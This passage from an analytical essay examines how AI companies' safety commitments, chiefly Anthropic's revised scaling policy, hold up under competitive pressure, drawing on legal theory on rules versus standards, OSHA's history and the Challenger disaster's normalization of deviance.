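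The more a company would lose by declaring a threshold crossed, the more pressure it faces to hide the fact. Suppose the declaration would cost it $10 billion, and it would lose $20 billion if outsiders caught it hiding the crossing. A company that cared only about money would be honest only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 50%. If the declaration cost $1 billion, any chance above 5% would be enough.

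Anthropic responded by making it less burdensome to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. It could instead have made concealment riskier by letting an outside evaluator decide whether the model had crossed it, while still requiring the safeguard after a declaration. A company that honestly declares a danger and then releases the model anyway gives the public valuable information, but the public may have little time to use it.

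The new policy doesn't entirely remove the pressure. A model that crosses the threshold for automated research can trigger an outside review of the risk report and, if Anthropic is far enough ahead, a delay. Anthropic revised the definition of that threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version makes clear that a steady pace of progress wouldn't count, even if AI tools were the only thing preventing a sharp slowdown. Anthropic sensibly explains that it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But people at a company will find it easier to notice flaws in a definition when they are about to meet it and face a review or delay.

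### Rules, standards and precision

Lawyers use the word "standard" in a narrow sense, in contrast to "rule". *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while courts decide afterwards what a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, required. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards usually cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

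Kaplow (2012) emphasises in *General Characteristics of Rules* that precision is a separate matter. A court might eventually work out a standard in as much detail as any rule, but that detail would come too late to guide the first driver whose case it heard.

Anthropic has moved from rules towards standards. Its earlier policies listed specific controls for each safety level, whereas its recommendations now call for a "strong argument" about safety. Anthropic considers a list of controls for future models too rigid. Karnofsky compares the new approach to the way drug companies have to satisfy the FDA, and says that anyone can usefully specify much less about safeguards for the most capable models.

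Drug companies, however, can't approve their own drugs. A standard works because someone else decides afterwards whether the conduct was good enough, but at Anthropic, its own executives normally decide. GovAI complained in its assessment of the February version that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic has since partly answered the complaint by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a release.

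When a regulator decides how strict a commitment should be, it faces a particular problem if the industry has only a few large companies. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that doesn't know how much a precaution costs the firms it oversees. If the regulator uses a standard, it can watch what firms do, infer their costs and then decide what to require. This works well with many small firms, but a single large firm knows that the regulator is watching and may deliberately take too little precaution.

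Suppose a safeguard is worth $10 billion to the public and costs a developer $6 billion to build in from the start or $12 billion to add later. If the developer leaves it out, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require it to be added, because adding it would cost more than it is worth. A developer that foresees this will leave it out. A rule announced beforehand would have secured the safeguard for $6 billion, provided the developer trusted the regulator to enforce it.

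The theory supports both rules and standards for AI. A few companies dominate the field and adding safeguards late may be expensive, which favours rules. But Kotowski and colleagues also find that standards become more attractive when the regulator is very unsure what to require, and nobody is sure what safeguards the next generation of models will need. Rules seem better for precautions that people already understand, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights, and standards for the rest.

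A precise rule can still address the wrong thing. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, issued more than 4,000 general standards shortly after it began work in the early 1970s. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986) recounts how the agency made industry bodies' voluntary guidelines compulsory. It specified the height of handrails, the thickness of the wood and the distance between the brackets, and people mocked it for requiring portable toilets for cowboys. Its detailed rules for guarding machines covered only 15% of machines. OSHA later suspected that its general rules might have contributed to the high injury rate in oil and gas drilling. Its report on fatal accidents in that industry attributed only a sixth of the deaths to equipment and over half to poor working procedures.

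Viscusi preferred the agency's later proposal for grain elevators, where dust can explode. It let employers choose between removing the dust whenever it was more than an eighth of an inch deep, sweeping at least once per shift, and installing equipment to control the dust. These options are precise enough for an inspector to check, but they let employers find the cheapest way to reduce the danger. An AI company could similarly promise, without committing to any particular filter, that hired experts will try for a thousand hours and fail to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It would still need to update the number of hours, because a test that was hard to pass last year may be easy this year.

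Voluntary frontier safety frameworks are now becoming the basis for laws, as OSHA's guidelines did. Companies wrote these frameworks assuming they could correct mistakes later. A legislator who makes one compulsory should check which details the company expected to revise.

### Gradual drift

Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, and a company in a race is under strong pressure to reason that way. Shortly before a launch, when a rival may be about to announce something better, its executives will decide whether a safeguard is good enough. If they expect to give in to the pressure, they are in the position of Professor Procrastinate and have a reason to give up control of the decision in advance.

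People can also abandon a safe practice without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to regard the breach as normal. She developed the idea from the destruction of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation at AI companies with three disasters, including *Challenger*.

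On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers from the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching Challenger the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings and had recorded the damage openly, but it looked more acceptable each time a shuttle came back safely. The schedule had also slipped several times. By 1986, engineers no longer had to show that a flight was safe before it could go ahead, and those who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

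The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the chance of disaster had been 4% on every flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely. AI companies make the same mistake if they treat each uneventful release as evidence that their tests are good enough, and the mistake is worse for them because each new model is more capable than the last.

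Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that produce this kind of drift: pressure to meet a schedule, false assurance from earlier successes, an organisation so divided that warnings don't reach the people in charge, and outside overseers who become too close to the company. They argue that AI companies already meet all four, but their evidence for this is mostly general. Because they chose three disasters as case studies, they can show how drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster. They acknowledge that AI companies worry about their own failures more openly than NASA did.

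Drift gives a company a reason to write down in advance what it will do. An engineer who can point to a written limit on erosion doesn't have to persuade anyone that this particular launch is dangerous. But Barkett and colleagues don't think more rules would be enough, because NASA's engineers followed the procedures when they objected, and so did the managers who overruled them. They mainly propose changing who decides. Safety staff should be able to stop a release without permission from the managers who want to ship it, and a company should need positive evidence of safety to move from each stage of a release to the next. Making a commitment hard to escape may therefore do more to limit drift than making it stricter.

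They also suggest a way to tell drift from learning. Companies that are learning would revise their policies in response to new information about safety, while those that are drifting would do so after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to test its models less often looks like learning, because staff had found that frequent deadlines made the tests worse. Its 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. The company gave competition as its main reason, but Karnofsky emphasises what he had learned about the old policy's effects on staff. The test would work better on revisions from many companies, although outsiders can't apply it to undisclosed changes.

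### What rivals can predict

When a company makes a precise commitment that is hard to escape, other companies also know what to expect from it. In the race models, trust matters because a company will hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely to do the same. A rival can more easily check whether a company has paused training on AI models above a certain size than whether the company is being responsible.

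However, predictability helps only with rivals that want to cooperate. If a company promises to pause until its safeguards are ready, a rival that wants to overtake it learns when to speed up and roughly how long it has. A conditional promise works better with both kinds of rival, because the company holds back only if the rival does too. But somebody has to determine whether the rival is holding back.

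Karnofsky doubts that strict wording can do much to constrain companies that don't care about safety, because he expects them to drop a strict commitment as soon as it becomes expensive. If he is right, strict commitments make the most difference at companies that care enough to honour a promise but might not do the right thing without one. Many companies may fit this description, and a company may start or stop fitting it as its leaders and investors change.

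### What each commitment does when a rival is close

A commitment is tested most when it is hard to keep. Suppose a company's dangerous new model needs four more months of work on its safeguards, and a rival is two months from releasing an equally capable one. The table compares what different commitments would require of the company. The last three come from an appendix to Anthropic's policy that sets out what Anthropic will do if its competitors are in a certain position.

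| Commitment | What it requires in this case | How the company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections | Keep the existing safeguards, but not finish the new ones | Rewrite the policy |
| Published goal with a date | Report that it missed the date | Choose easier goals next time |
| If-then rule, such as "if a model crosses the threshold, finish the safeguards first" | Wait four months | Decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, or use an exit clause |
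| Anthropic's commitment if it is in the lead | Nothing, because a rival is close | No need to |
| Anthropic's commitment if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Wait until its own are at least as good | Find the evidence about one competitor too weak |
| Anthropic's commitment if a competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily wait | Decide that it would cost more |

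Anthropic's commitment for when it leads applies if the company has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because delay shrinks the lead, the company has in effect promised to give up its lead for safety but not to fall behind, much like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*. The policy doesn't define how large a significant lead is.

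Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, so it may already have, or soon have, a model of the required kind. It is much less likely to have clear evidence that nobody else is close, because Amodei thinks the gaps between American companies are small. The company's firmest promise therefore probably doesn't apply to its current situation.

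The commitment about competitors with strong safeguards covers the opposite situation, in which every company that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they do overall, and delay its own models until it can. But the commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive company could release Anthropic from it without doing anything dangerous. Suppose there are four such competitors, all of them are careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, Anthropic has only a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four.

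If every developer adopted this clause, it would help preserve good behaviour once they were all careful, because no company could fall below the others. But it wouldn't make them careful in the first place, since companies that all had weak safeguards could keep the commitment without improving. Anthropic says it will try to make its own safety easy for others to verify, and hopes they will do the same.

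Neither of Anthropic's two commitments to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case its policy was rewritten to deal with. In such a race, the company still has to keep its ASL-3 protections and follow its marginal-risk procedure, and it may choose to wait. Karnofsky defends the gap by arguing that Anthropic often can't tell how careful its competitors are, so a promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about them could force it into a very damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He describes the two commitments as a way to signal the company's intentions, and thinks that neither their benefits nor their drawbacks are large.

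GovAI compares three options for Anthropic. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. GovAI prefers the third option, which Anthropic chose, although it thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. GovAI also regrets losing the signal that a pause would have sent, since admitting to high risk in a report that justifies a release won't cause the same alarm. The temptation that GovAI associates with the exit clause also remains, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger.

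Anthropic also had other options. GovAI suggests that the company could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. These commitments would be a small burden, and a rival's carelessness would be a poor reason to break them.

A company could also promise to wait up to six weeks for unfinished safeguards, whatever its rivals did, and after that to go ahead only with its board's approval and a public explanation. Anthropic's postponement of its training run suggests that a leading developer can bear a delay of that length. Such a promise would be precise and could be hard to escape, and the company would know in advance roughly how far it might fall behind. But six weeks would not be enough for a danger that takes a year to fix, and a company might come to treat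 that delay as all the caution it owed.
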